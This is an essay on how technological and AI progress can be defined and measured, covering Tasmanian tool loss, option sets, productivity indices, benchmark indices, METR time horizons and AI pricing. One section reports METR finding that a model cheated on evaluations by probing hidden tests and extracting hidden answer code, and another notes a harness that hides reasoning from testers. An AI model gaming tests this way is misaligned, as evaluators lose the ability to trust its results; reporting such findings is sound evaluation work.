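Taken literally, inclusion almost never holds between two dates in history. In 1600 a sailor could land on Mauritius and see a living dodo. Nobody can do that now, so today's option set does not contain that of 1600, whatever people have invented since. Comparing techniques alone, and ignoring changes in resources, doesn't solve the problem, because people lose techniques too. Mokyr points out that tacit knowledge, which nobody can write down, dies with the person who has it. Even simple and valuable knowledge can disappear. The Dutch East India Company kept citrus trees at the Cape of Good Hope in the mid-seventeenth century, yet a historian Mokyr quotes says that the use of fresh fruit against scurvy "kept on being rediscovered and lost".

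The most debated case of technological loss is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich reports that when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. He argues that the Tasmanians had lost, or never developed, bone tools, fishhooks, nets, spear-throwers and cold-weather clothing. The evidence is clearest for bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years or so.

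Henrich explains the losses by the number of people who could learn from one another. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, but most copies are worse than the original. Occasionally a learner gets lucky and ends up better than the person they copied, which is more likely to happen in a larger group. The average change in skill at each step is

Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

where α is the skill that a typical copy loses, β is how much the copies vary, N is the number of learners and ε is a constant of about 0.577. Skill grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − ε). When α is seven times β, the threshold is about 620 learners. For a harder skill, with α eight times β, it is about 1,670. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had roughly 800, so the islanders could have gone on improving the easier skill while they gradually lost the harder one.

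Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute both the model and the history in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They say bone points are the only artefact type we know the Tasmanians gave up, and that these were easy to make by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface. Later Tasmanians made more difficult things, including woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people in small societies copied the best performer, since many studies find that they learn mainly from their parents.

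Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people often learn from their parents first and then copy someone more successful. Adding learning from parents to the model slows the change in skill but does not move the threshold, as long as people sometimes copy the best. They also cite laboratory experiments in which group size affected how much skill people accumulated. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper. The critics, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, answered in *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), whose subtitle calls the Tasmanian effect a red herring.

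The option-set definition applies whoever is right about the cause. Both sides accept that the Tasmanians stopped making bone points, and Henrich adds that their stone tools became smaller and finer. If they lost one technique and gained another, neither the earlier nor the later option set contains the other, and calling the change overall a decline requires a further standard. Henrich and Read (2006) both judge the toolkit by what people needed it for. Henrich calls the losses "maladaptive" and judges tools by how effective they are, while Read, in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, thinks the Tasmanians had tools "sufficient for the tasks at hand".

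Early European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish and refused it when offered. Some archaeologists doubt that the Tasmanians' ancestors ever fished. If they did, then under a definition without goals, losing the ability to catch fish should count against an advance, even though nobody on the island wanted fish. This differs from what people usually mean by technological decline.

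Historians also underestimate earlier option sets because many techniques leave no trace. Criticalmaas cites the wooden towers, 400 to 700 feet tall, that the Kushans built in the second century near modern Peshawar. Lightning repeatedly set them on fire, and they burned down entirely. If we know mainly about people who built in stone, we may wrongly think later societies kept every earlier technique.

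### What counts as one option, and at what price?

Whether people have lost an option also depends on how we describe it. Around the end of 2010, the last laboratory that processed Kodachrome, a colour slide film, stopped doing so. People could still take a colour photograph, but they could no longer take a Kodachrome slide. If we describe options very specifically, almost every change in production destroys one, so hardly any change counts as an advance. A description as broad as "make a picture" avoids this, but then nobody gains an option either.

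People normally describe options by the differences they care about, which is one way goals re-enter the definition. A photographer who loves Kodachrome's reds will list different options from a parent who wants a picture of a birthday party.

Trivial additions are also a problem. A paint company that introduces a new shade of beige, and keeps selling all the others, enlarges the option set. So does a chemist who discovers an antibiotic. The defender can accept that both are advances, even if the new shade is a small one. But inclusion alone gives no reason to call the antibiotic the larger advance, because neither addition contains the other. Counting the new options would be worse, because the company could easily introduce a thousand shades, which would then count as a larger advance than the antibiotic.

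Almost anything is possible with enough effort and resources. In the early 1940s doctors could treat a patient with penicillin, but they had so little of it that they recovered it from patients' urine and reused it. If an option set lists only what somebody can manage to do once, the factories that later mass-produced penicillin did not add the option of treating a patient with it. By that standard, the Tasmanians may never have lost bone points either, since someone with a bone, a rock and some patience could presumably have worked out how to make one.

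Mokyr faces the same difficulty with knowledge. He says that when knowledge becomes very hard to obtain, it could in the limit be considered to have disappeared. That seems right, but somebody has to decide how hard it must be to obtain before it counts as having disappeared.

The defender can avoid choosing a cut-off by counting each option as a whole bundle of things that a society could do with all its labour, land and materials. Treating one patient and treating a million are then different options. Making penicillin with fewer resources enlarges the set because more people can have it without anyone giving up anything else. This improves on the simple list, but it makes the value of a technique depend on local resources. A machine that saves labour but burns more coal may enlarge the set in a country with plenty of coal and add nothing in one with hardly any. We could compare the labour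 with the coal by their prices, but prices depend on what people want.

### More options, worse outcomes

A person who gains an option can usually ignore it, which is why a larger option set seems harmless. This reasoning fails when other people gain the option as well. Suppose that two rivals can only refrain from arming, and that each gets a payoff of 3, where higher numbers stand for outcomes that the rival prefers. Then somebody invents a weapon, and the payoffs become:

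| | Second rival refrains | Second rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **First rival refrains** | 3 each | First gets 0, second gets 4 |
| **First rival arms** | First gets 4, second gets 0 | 1 each |

Each rival does better by arming, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other refrains and 1 instead of 0 if the other arms. So both arm and end up with 1 each instead of 3, although they could still do exactly what they did before.

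Whether the rivals' option set has grown depends on what we put in it. If it contains actions, each rival has gained one. If it contains the outcomes the two could bring about together, it still includes peace and has gained three others. If it contains only what each rival can secure alone, both have lost something, because each could previously count on facing an unarmed opponent and now neither can secure that by its own choice. The most either can now guarantee itself is a payoff of 1.

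A defender could adopt this last version and deny that the weapon was an advance, but most new techniques take away something that people could count on. Once some people have cars, nobody can count on a street without traffic. It seems better to say that the weapon expanded what the rivals can do but did not make them better off. The payoffs reflect what the rivals want, so they measure how well the rivals fare, not what they can do.

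But then the definition is less attractive than it first appeared. Having more options is always at least as good as having fewer, whatever a person's goals, only if that person controls the choice. The two rivals would together control the choice if they could make a binding agreement. Without one, they can predict the bad outcome and still be unable to avoid it.

### Useful knowledge

We could instead define advance by what people know. Mokyr uses "useful knowledge" for beliefs about natural phenomena, and he defines a society's total as all such beliefs in living people's minds or in storage devices such as books. A discovery adds to this total, which is different from adding a technique. The Chinese under the Song dynasty understood optics but did not use their understanding to make eyeglasses. Edward Jenner discovered smallpox vaccination in 1796 without knowing why it worked. Vaccination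 was enormously successful, but it led to no further vaccines until the germ theory of disease.

So either knowledge or the set of options can grow without the other growing much. Knowing why a technique works also makes it easier to improve. According to Mokyr, techniques tend to be dead ends when people know little more than that they work.

The word "useful" still depends on people's goals. Mokyr says that production technology is the manipulation of nature "for our material purposes", and he includes knowledge of materials, energy and living things because people can use it this way. He admits that leaving out knowledge that helps people manipulate one another is somewhat arbitrary. He also thinks it is pointless to argue about whether the beliefs involved are correct, since theories we now reject have had great practical influence. On this definition, a society could increase its useful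 knowledge by adopting a mistaken theory.

We could require knowledge to be true rather than useful. A society's knowledge would then grow whenever someone learned a new fact and nobody forgot an old one. This definition needs no goal, but it relies on inclusion again and has the same gaps. A researcher who counts the pebbles on a beach adds to knowledge, and we can't say that a physicist adds more until we have some idea of which facts matter. The total also wouldn't change if a million more people learned to read a map, since somebody already knew how. Mokyr therefore considers how much knowledge there is, how widely people share it, and how easily they can obtain it.

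### Energy and efficiency

Energy has the advantage of coming in standard units. In the 1940s the anthropologist Leslie White argued that culture develops as people harness more energy per head each year, or as they use it more efficiently. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale that classifies civilisations on other worlds by their power use. A Type I civilisation uses about as much power as humanity did then, roughly 4 × 10^12 watts. A Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10^26 watts, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of its galaxy, about 4 × 10^37 watts.

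A scale in watts can rank any two societies, which inclusion can't do. But a household that insulates its roof and burns half as much fuel to stay just as warm moves down the scale, and a town that leaves its streetlights on all day moves up. White's law allows for the first case because it counts efficiency as well as energy. However, White measured what the energy achieved in terms of goods and services that meet human needs, so his standard depends on those needs.

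Even the word "harness" suggests a purpose, since a forest fire releases a lot of energy that nobody harnesses. Kardashev had good reason to focus on power, because he wanted to know how strong a radio signal another civilisation could send.

Efficiency depends on purpose even more directly. Energy is never created or destroyed, so every device would be 100 per cent efficient if we counted all the energy that comes out of it or stays inside. To get any other figure, we have to decide which part is useful. An old-fashioned light bulb turns roughly 5 per cent of its electricity into visible light and nearly all the rest into heat, which makes it an inefficient lamp. But some farmers use these bulbs to keep chicks warm, and an LED bulb, though a more efficient lamp, would give off too little heat for that.

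Anyone can check that one bulb gives more light than another from the same electricity, whether or not they want more light. But light per watt is only a scale for comparing bulbs, and doesn't by itself set a standard for which bulb is better.

### Adding up output by price

Economists usually look for technical advance in productivity, which is output per unit of input. On a farm that grows only wheat, they can compare tonnes of wheat per hour of work. An economy produces haircuts, steel and software, which share no useful physical unit, so economists weight each product by its price. Total factor productivity is an index of all outputs divided by an index of all inputs, such as labour and machinery. Economists often treat its growth as a sign of better technology.

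Suppose a workshop makes 100 chairs and 100 bowls a month. After it reorganises its benches, it makes 80 chairs and 160 bowls from the same timber, equipment and hours of work. If a chair sells for £10 and a bowl for £1, the value of its output falls from £1,100 to £960, so its productivity drops by about 13 per cent. If both sell for £2, the same change in output raises its value from £400 to £480, so productivity rises by 20 per cent.

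Prices depend partly on what buyers want, and they give more weight to buyers with more money. They also leave out anything that nobody buys or sells, such as the sawdust the workshop blows into its neighbour's garden. Productivity is still a reasonable measure, because people generally want an economy to produce things that somebody wants. But a statistician who reports that productivity rose has used buyers' preferences to add up output, even if the report doesn't mention them.

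If the workshop had gone on to make 110 chairs and 160 bowls from the same inputs, its productivity would have risen at any positive prices. This result doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. But it holds because the workshop can make everything it made before and more, which is another case of an option set growing.

### Capabilities that serve almost any goal

The best reply from someone who thinks advance can be defined without goals is that some capabilities are useful for almost any goal. An orchestra, an army, a hospital and a monastery have very different aims, but all can use clean water, cheap power and a quick way to send messages. John Rawls used a similar idea in political philosophy when he described "primary goods", which a rational person would want whatever else they wanted. This is probably also the best way to understand what The Roots of Progress calls progress in capabilities.

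A society that gains cheap electricity but forgets how to carve one kind of whistle has not strictly enlarged its option set, because it has lost an option. Yet we can be fairly confident that it has advanced, even if we know little about its people's goals. Under inclusion, a change is not an advance if it serves any conceivable goal worse, whereas this approach requires only that it serve most goals better. This approach therefore ranks many more cases, including many inventions that people commonly call advances.

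But the defender has to explain which goals count towards "most". If all conceivable goals count, it is unclear that electricity passes, because for every goal it helps with, we can describe another it hinders, such as keeping a valley free of electric light. We have no more neutral a way to count goals than to count options. The claim is much more plausible if it covers only the goals that people have or are likely to have, but it then rests on facts about human beings, who get cold, fall ill and need to coordinate. Such a standard does not presuppose any particular goal, but it still depends on goals.

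The arming case also limits the reply. A weapon serves many goals because it can help its owner protect or obtain almost anything, which is why both rivals acquire one. But its general usefulness does not show that they will be better off when both have it.

For many practical purposes, the reply is still good enough. A government planning for people born fifty years from now can't know what they will want, but it can reasonably expect them to benefit from good health, cheap energy and knowledge of how things work, and it can call growth in these an advance. If they turn out to be hermits who want only darkness and silence, the government will have been wrong about them, but planning for that would have been strange.

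## When several standards disagree: how AI progress is measured

Clean water and cheap power serve so many goals that a society gaining both has almost certainly advanced. Judging a change is harder when it improves one thing and worsens another. Suppose an engineer replaces an old system, which scores 4 out of 10 for speed and 8 for reliability, with a new one that scores 7 and 6. Neither is better in both respects, so the ranking is only partial until somebody decides how much each criterion matters. If speed has weight w and reliability has the remaining 1 − w, the new system is better when

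7w + 6(1 − w) > 4w + 8(1 − w)

which simplifies to w > 0.4. A courier firm that gives speed half the weight will call the replacement an advance. A hospital that gives speed a quarter of the weight will call it a step back, even though the two agree on all four scores.

We also can't interpret a weight without knowing the units. If the engineer had marked speed out of 100, with the old system scoring 40 and the new one 70, the new one would be better whenever speed had more than about 0.06 of the total weight.

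One way to avoid weights is to count how many criteria the new system wins on. Suppose three systems have these scores on three criteria:

| | Speed | Reliability | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **System B** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **System C** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose a company compares three AI systems on speed, reliability and ease of use. System B beats A on reliability and ease of use, C beats B on speed and ease of use, and A beats C on speed and reliability. The company could replace A with B, B with C, and C with A, and truthfully announce each time that the new system beat its predecessor on two of the three criteria. Every step would be an advance by that rule, yet the company would end up selling its original system. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern in majority voting in the eighteenth century, with voters in place of criteria.

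Fixed weights rule out such a cycle because they give each system a single total, and totals can't rise at every step and end up where they started. With equal weights, all three systems total 6, so none of the releases is an advance. If speed counts double, the totals for A, B and C are 9, 7 and 8, so replacing A with B was a mistake. A series of advances therefore has an overall direction only if the same standard applies throughout and that standard can't produce a cycle.

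### Smaller disks

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, made disk drives a famous example of conflicting standards in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). In 1980, when minicomputer makers used 8-inch drives, Seagate Technology introduced a 5.25-inch hard drive. According to Shortform's *Case Studies in Innovation*, a summary of the book, the new drive held a sixth as much data and took five times as long to find it. By the minicomputer makers' standard it was a step back, and they were not interested.

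But it was smaller, which mattered to companies that made desktop computers. The Computer History Museum's *1980* records that a 10-megabyte model from late 1981 made Seagate a major supplier for the XT, IBM's first personal computer with a hard drive. After IBM released the AT in 1984, hard drives became standard equipment on new personal computers. A weighted sum doesn't describe these buyers' standard very well, because no amount of extra storage makes up for a drive that won't fit in the case.

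Buyers had responded similarly to the 8-inch drive. Mainframe makers used 14-inch drives and wanted more capacity at a lower cost per megabyte, which 8-inch drives could not offer at first. Eventually every manufacturer of 14-inch drives failed. A buyer could have been right to reject the smaller drives on sale that year but still misjudged which kind of drive was worth developing.

By another measure, the industry moved in one direction throughout. Engineers could fit about 50 kilobits of data on a square inch of disk in 1967, 12 megabits in 1981 and 1,100 megabits in 1995. You couldn't tell from these figures alone that the new drives of 1980 held less than the old ones.

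### One number from many benchmarks

AI companies usually announce a model with a table of benchmark scores. Google's table for Gemini 3 showed it ahead of its rivals on nineteen benchmarks, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes. When one model beats another on every test, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights, at least for what the tests cover. But models released several years apart are difficult to compare, because early models score close to zero on the hardest recent tests, recent models get nearly everything right on the old ones, and many pairs of models have never been run on the same test.

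The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by putting all the models on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise as models become more capable. The model's expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D))

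where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. On their scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should therefore score about 23 per cent and GPT-5 about 88 per cent.

Capability, difficulty and slope can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues searched for the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method can compare two models with no benchmarks in common, as long as other models link the benchmarks each was tested on. For example, if one model was tested only on old benchmarks and another only on new ones, the scores of a third model tested on some of each show how much harder the new ones are.

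The scale has no natural zero or unit. If we added 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would the predicted scores. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch's published index uses the same approach with newer data and larger numbers.

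Nobody chooses explicit weights for the index, but the choice of benchmarks has much the same effect. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight without changing the questions. They think their collection is probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. The index doesn't include speed or price, so a model that took a week to answer each question could rank above one that took a second.

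They also accept that a single number cannot fully describe what an AI system can do. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing faults in real software, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The predictions were still good overall, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

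The distances between scores are also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The size of a step on the index similarly depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. Stretching the top of the scale and compressing the bottom would keep all the systems in the same order but change how fast AI seemed to be progressing in each period. The index is therefore better evidence of which of two models is more capable than of how much more capable it is.

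### Why do the scores rise together?

The index works as well as it does because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI studied this pattern using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models. The method then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

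The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and every benchmark had a positive weight in it. Models that scored highly on it tended to be good at graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and programming. The researcher filled in missing scores using models with similar results on other benchmarks, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are. But earlier studies had also found a large common factor.

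The second component was only borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to tests of operating a computer or doing office tasks, and negative weights to tests of video understanding and very difficult mathematics. The researcher named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

The first component alone does not establish that there is one direction of progress and that all the companies are moving along it. Epoch describes two situations that would produce roughly the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Similarly,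 we could not tell from a pupil's school report whether her marks rose in every subject because she had learned to concentrate or because her parents had hired a tutor for each one.

Epoch takes Claudiness as some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on making its models good at programming and at acting on a user's behalf, but they were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. In a deep world, where one ability governs everything, we would expect more of the improvement to carry over. Companies' heavy spending on training data for particular industries also suggests a contingent world, although they might spend as much in a deep world if training on one industry's tasks helped with others. Epoch acknowledges that the evidence is weak, and the real world is probably somewhere between the two.

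The difference affects what we can infer about goals from the first component. In a deep world, the component measures something about AI systems that developers discovered and might not be able to split up even if they wanted to. In a contingent world, it largely reflects what developers and their customers chose to pay for. AI would still have a direction in that case, since models would be improving on many scales, but the direction would depend on people continuing to want those improvements.

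People also choose the tests. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, uses a definition in which a community of researchers typically chooses a benchmark as a shared framework for comparing models. If researchers mostly choose tasks on which they hope to see improvement, the analysis will find a common factor of improvement among them. It can't show that newer models are worse in some other respect unless someone includes a test of it. For example, if Epoch added the electricity used per answer, that measure might not improve with the others.

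Epoch suggests finding an unusual test that developers have not trained their models on and checking whether its results follow the general factor. This would be a good experiment, but it is hard to run because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on and so can't tell which tests would be unusual for them.

### How long a task, and what kind?

The length of a task may seem a more natural scale than an index. METR calculates a system's time horizon with a statistical model. In the basic version, the chance that the system completes a task is

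p = σ(β(log₂h − log₂t))

where t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the system's time horizon and β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50 per cent.

METR's average value for β on its original tasks was roughly 0.6. At that value, a system with a one-hour horizon at 50 per cent success would complete about 23 per cent of four-hour tasks and 77 per cent of fifteen-minute ones. Its horizon at 80 per cent success would be only about twelve minutes. The 50 per cent horizon may be enough for somebody who can easily check the work, but others will prefer the 80 per cent horizon or a stricter one.

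The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine benchmarks. In software, mathematics competitions and science questions, the leading models of the time had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about 0.6 times a year, much more slowly than horizons in the other areas.

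METR found no area where progress was clearly slower than exponential, which is some evidence that AI is advancing broadly. But the data came mostly from benchmarks. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than real ones, partly because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. It also notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills that these benchmarks hardly test. The models have improved a great deal since 2025, but newer scores on the same benchmarks would not measure those skills any better.

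For some tasks, length is a poor measure of difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7 per cent of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4 per cent about videos lasting half an hour to an hour. At that rate of decline, its score would fall below 50 per cent only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR did not conclude from this that the model had a very long time horizon. A question about a long film may require someone to find only two or three moments in it, so a longer film does not necessarily make the question much harder. METR similarly found that the price offered for freelance programming jobs did not predict how well OpenAI's o1 model did them.

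METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's ordinary work. The human times used to measure the horizon are closer to those of a new employee or an outside contractor, who doesn't know the organisation and has to work from the instructions. An experienced employee might finish the same job in an hour because she remembers why her colleagues built the system as they did.

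### One model, several scores

The rules for marking a test can matter as much as the tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

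METR calculated Sol's time horizon under three rules:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first rule, METR's usual one, measures how well the model does what it has been asked to do. It may underestimate the model's ability, since Sol might have solved some of these tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. The third rule measures how well the model gets a passing mark by any means. That would be an odd standard for an employer, but a security team worried about what Sol might do in their network could reasonably want to know how good it is at finding faults in a system. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is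 so wide.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, partly because of other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. METR had to use a broader view of progress to interpret the measurement, whereas people usually hope to learn about progress from the measurement itself.

The ARC Prize Foundation obtained very different scores for a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same tasks when it changed the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The tasks, from its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, are unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

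The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter lets a model use features that its developer designed for it. For Astra, these features keep its internal reasoning between turns and compress long conversations so that it can continue them. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when the testers turned off its extra reasoning, far above its best score on the Standard harness.

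Both scores are legitimate. The lower one is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they are all tested under the same conditions. The higher one may be more useful to a customer who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own tools. But comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's Standard-harness score of 7.8 per cent. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that keeping Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations greatly increased its score. Much of the apparent jump from Sol to Astra therefore came from the change of harness, although Astra's 62.7 per cent was still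 a large improvement on Sol's 7.8.

The two harnesses also differ in monitorability, which is how easily people supervising a model can tell what it is doing, for example by reading its reasoning. On the Standard harness, Astra carries its plans forward in notes that ARC Prize can read. The adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, so outsiders can inspect less of the higher-scoring run. OpenAI calls Astra "our most aligned model", meaning roughly that it is the best at understanding and doing what users intend. But a model can get better at doing what people want while becoming harder to check, and its score on the games wouldn't reflect either change.

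ARC Prize also had trouble finding a single standard for cost. It paid the people who took its tests about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Counting only the energy their brains used, priced as electricity, the cost would have been less than a tenth of a cent. Whether AI is now cheaper or more expensive than a person at these games could depend on which figure we use.

### The price of a token and the price of a task

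Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) examines how quickly the price fell between January 2025 and July 2026. Tracking each model's list price for as long as it was on sale gives a fall of about 7 per cent a year. But a new model often costs about as much as the older one it surpasses, so this method misses most of the improvement in what buyers get for their money.

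Zhu therefore estimated how price varied with capability, using a scale built from benchmark scores much like Epoch's. On the main estimate, the price per token at a constant level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year. The average list price of the models in the study rose slightly over the period, so the fall came entirely from more capable models going on sale. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, when important new models entered the market. The capability-adjusted price index did not fall between January and July 2026.

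This estimate relies on the distances between models on the capability scale. Zhu identified six benchmarks that seemed to work differently for models released in different years, perhaps because some of the newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing the six left the ranking of the models almost unchanged (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998), but it made the estimated price fall much smaller under two of the three statistical methods. The three methods gave falls of about 40 to 59 per cent a year with all the benchmarks, and about 29 to 32 per cent without the six.

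Two people could therefore agree on the order of all the models and still disagree about how fast the price of capability was falling. This is a practical reason to worry about the spacing of scores on an index like Epoch's.

Buyers generally want a finished task, though, and tokens are only a means to it. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens to solve a problem, the solution costs 50 per cent more. Zhu tried to measure the price per task at constant capability, but the three resulting series disagreed on whether it had risen or fallen, and all were consistent with no change. The main reason was that Zhu had only a single measurement of how many tokens each model used, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. Zhu has now withdrawn the price-per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper.

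Zhu cites a much faster fall estimated by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, who found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They looked for the cheapest way of reaching each level, whereas Zhu averaged over a much wider range of models. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's frontier of cheapest options, so the data can't be used to test their estimate. The frontier estimate suits a buyer who is free to switch to the cheapest suitable model every month, but a buyer tied to a particular supplier may see very little of that fall.

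### From code to software that people use

Programmers now have AI tools that complete lines as they type, tools that write code alongside them and tools that work through a task on their own. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their code. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, before many people were using such tools. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three kinds:

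| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

All six figures describe the same developers, and someone could cite any of them as the effect of AI on programming. The effect looks like a revolution when measured in lines of code, but like a useful improvement when measured in releases. Releases are much closer to what customers care about, since a longer program doesn't in itself make anyone better off.

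Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still have to do. Someone has to review the code, decide whether to include it and prepare it for release, and more code does not give reviewers more time. Their estimates imply that AI output is a poor substitute for this human effort. If that remains true, even unlimited amounts of code would produce only a limited increase in releases. Better tools could raise the limit by taking over more of the review or by writing code that needs less of it.

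The researchers also looked at Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications rose overall, with a sharp rise in Apple's store and almost no rise in SourceForge. But the total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase in any of the four. A growing share of them attracted almost no users. The extra applications may be of low quality, or people may need more time to find them, and the researchers can't tell which from the data.

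The developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, although the researchers checked that the two groups had been following similar trends beforehand. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which might account for a large part of the benefit. For example, a bank could benefit from replacing its accounting program without any effect on download figures.

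The evidence of progress is strongest for the device and for what developers can do with it, and weaker for the lives of the people who use the software. Even a rise in downloads would not show that their lives had improved, since an application can be popular because it is hard to stop using.

### Should the field have a single goal?

Some people hope to choose between these measures by setting a goal for the field, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. They could then judge every benchmark by how well it tracked progress towards that goal. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that treating AGI as the goal makes it harder to choose good goals. One of the six "traps" it describes is that a shared term creates an illusion of agreement between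 people who want different things.

Another trap is to present a goal as purely technical when it depends on social or ethical values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence, like health, depends on such values, because anyone who defines it has to assume that some abilities are more desirable than others. A definition of AGI that requires a system to perform well in most paid jobs, for instance, gives no direct weight to caring for a relative at home. OpenAI's 2018 definition, which refers to "economically valuable work", is of this kind. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that it reduces complicated scientific and social questions to economic ones.

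They call it a "goal lottery" when luck or incentives lead researchers to adopt goals that have too little merit of their own. For example, researchers may pursue the highest score on a popular benchmark because it can bring attention and money, even if the score is a poor guide to how the model will work in practice. They are also sceptical of ARC because it attracts the same kind of competition, although its designers wanted to encourage more varied research. They warn that researchers can use a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for, as when a company promises a machine that can do anything without saying which tasks it should do first, or for whom.

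Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The figure was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, only a little lower than the 0.79 for those from the same category. Since very different tests rank the models so similarly, researchers have some reason to think that "general capability" is real and to treat progress towards it as a single thing.

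The correlations may overstate how closely AI abilities are related. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks covering a long period will agree more, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Two abilities could rise together for years without having much to do with each other, just as shoe size and vocabulary both increase with age in children from four to fourteen. The more demanding test is whether different benchmarks rank models released at about the same time in the same order, and the specialisation of the Claude models shows that they sometimes don't.

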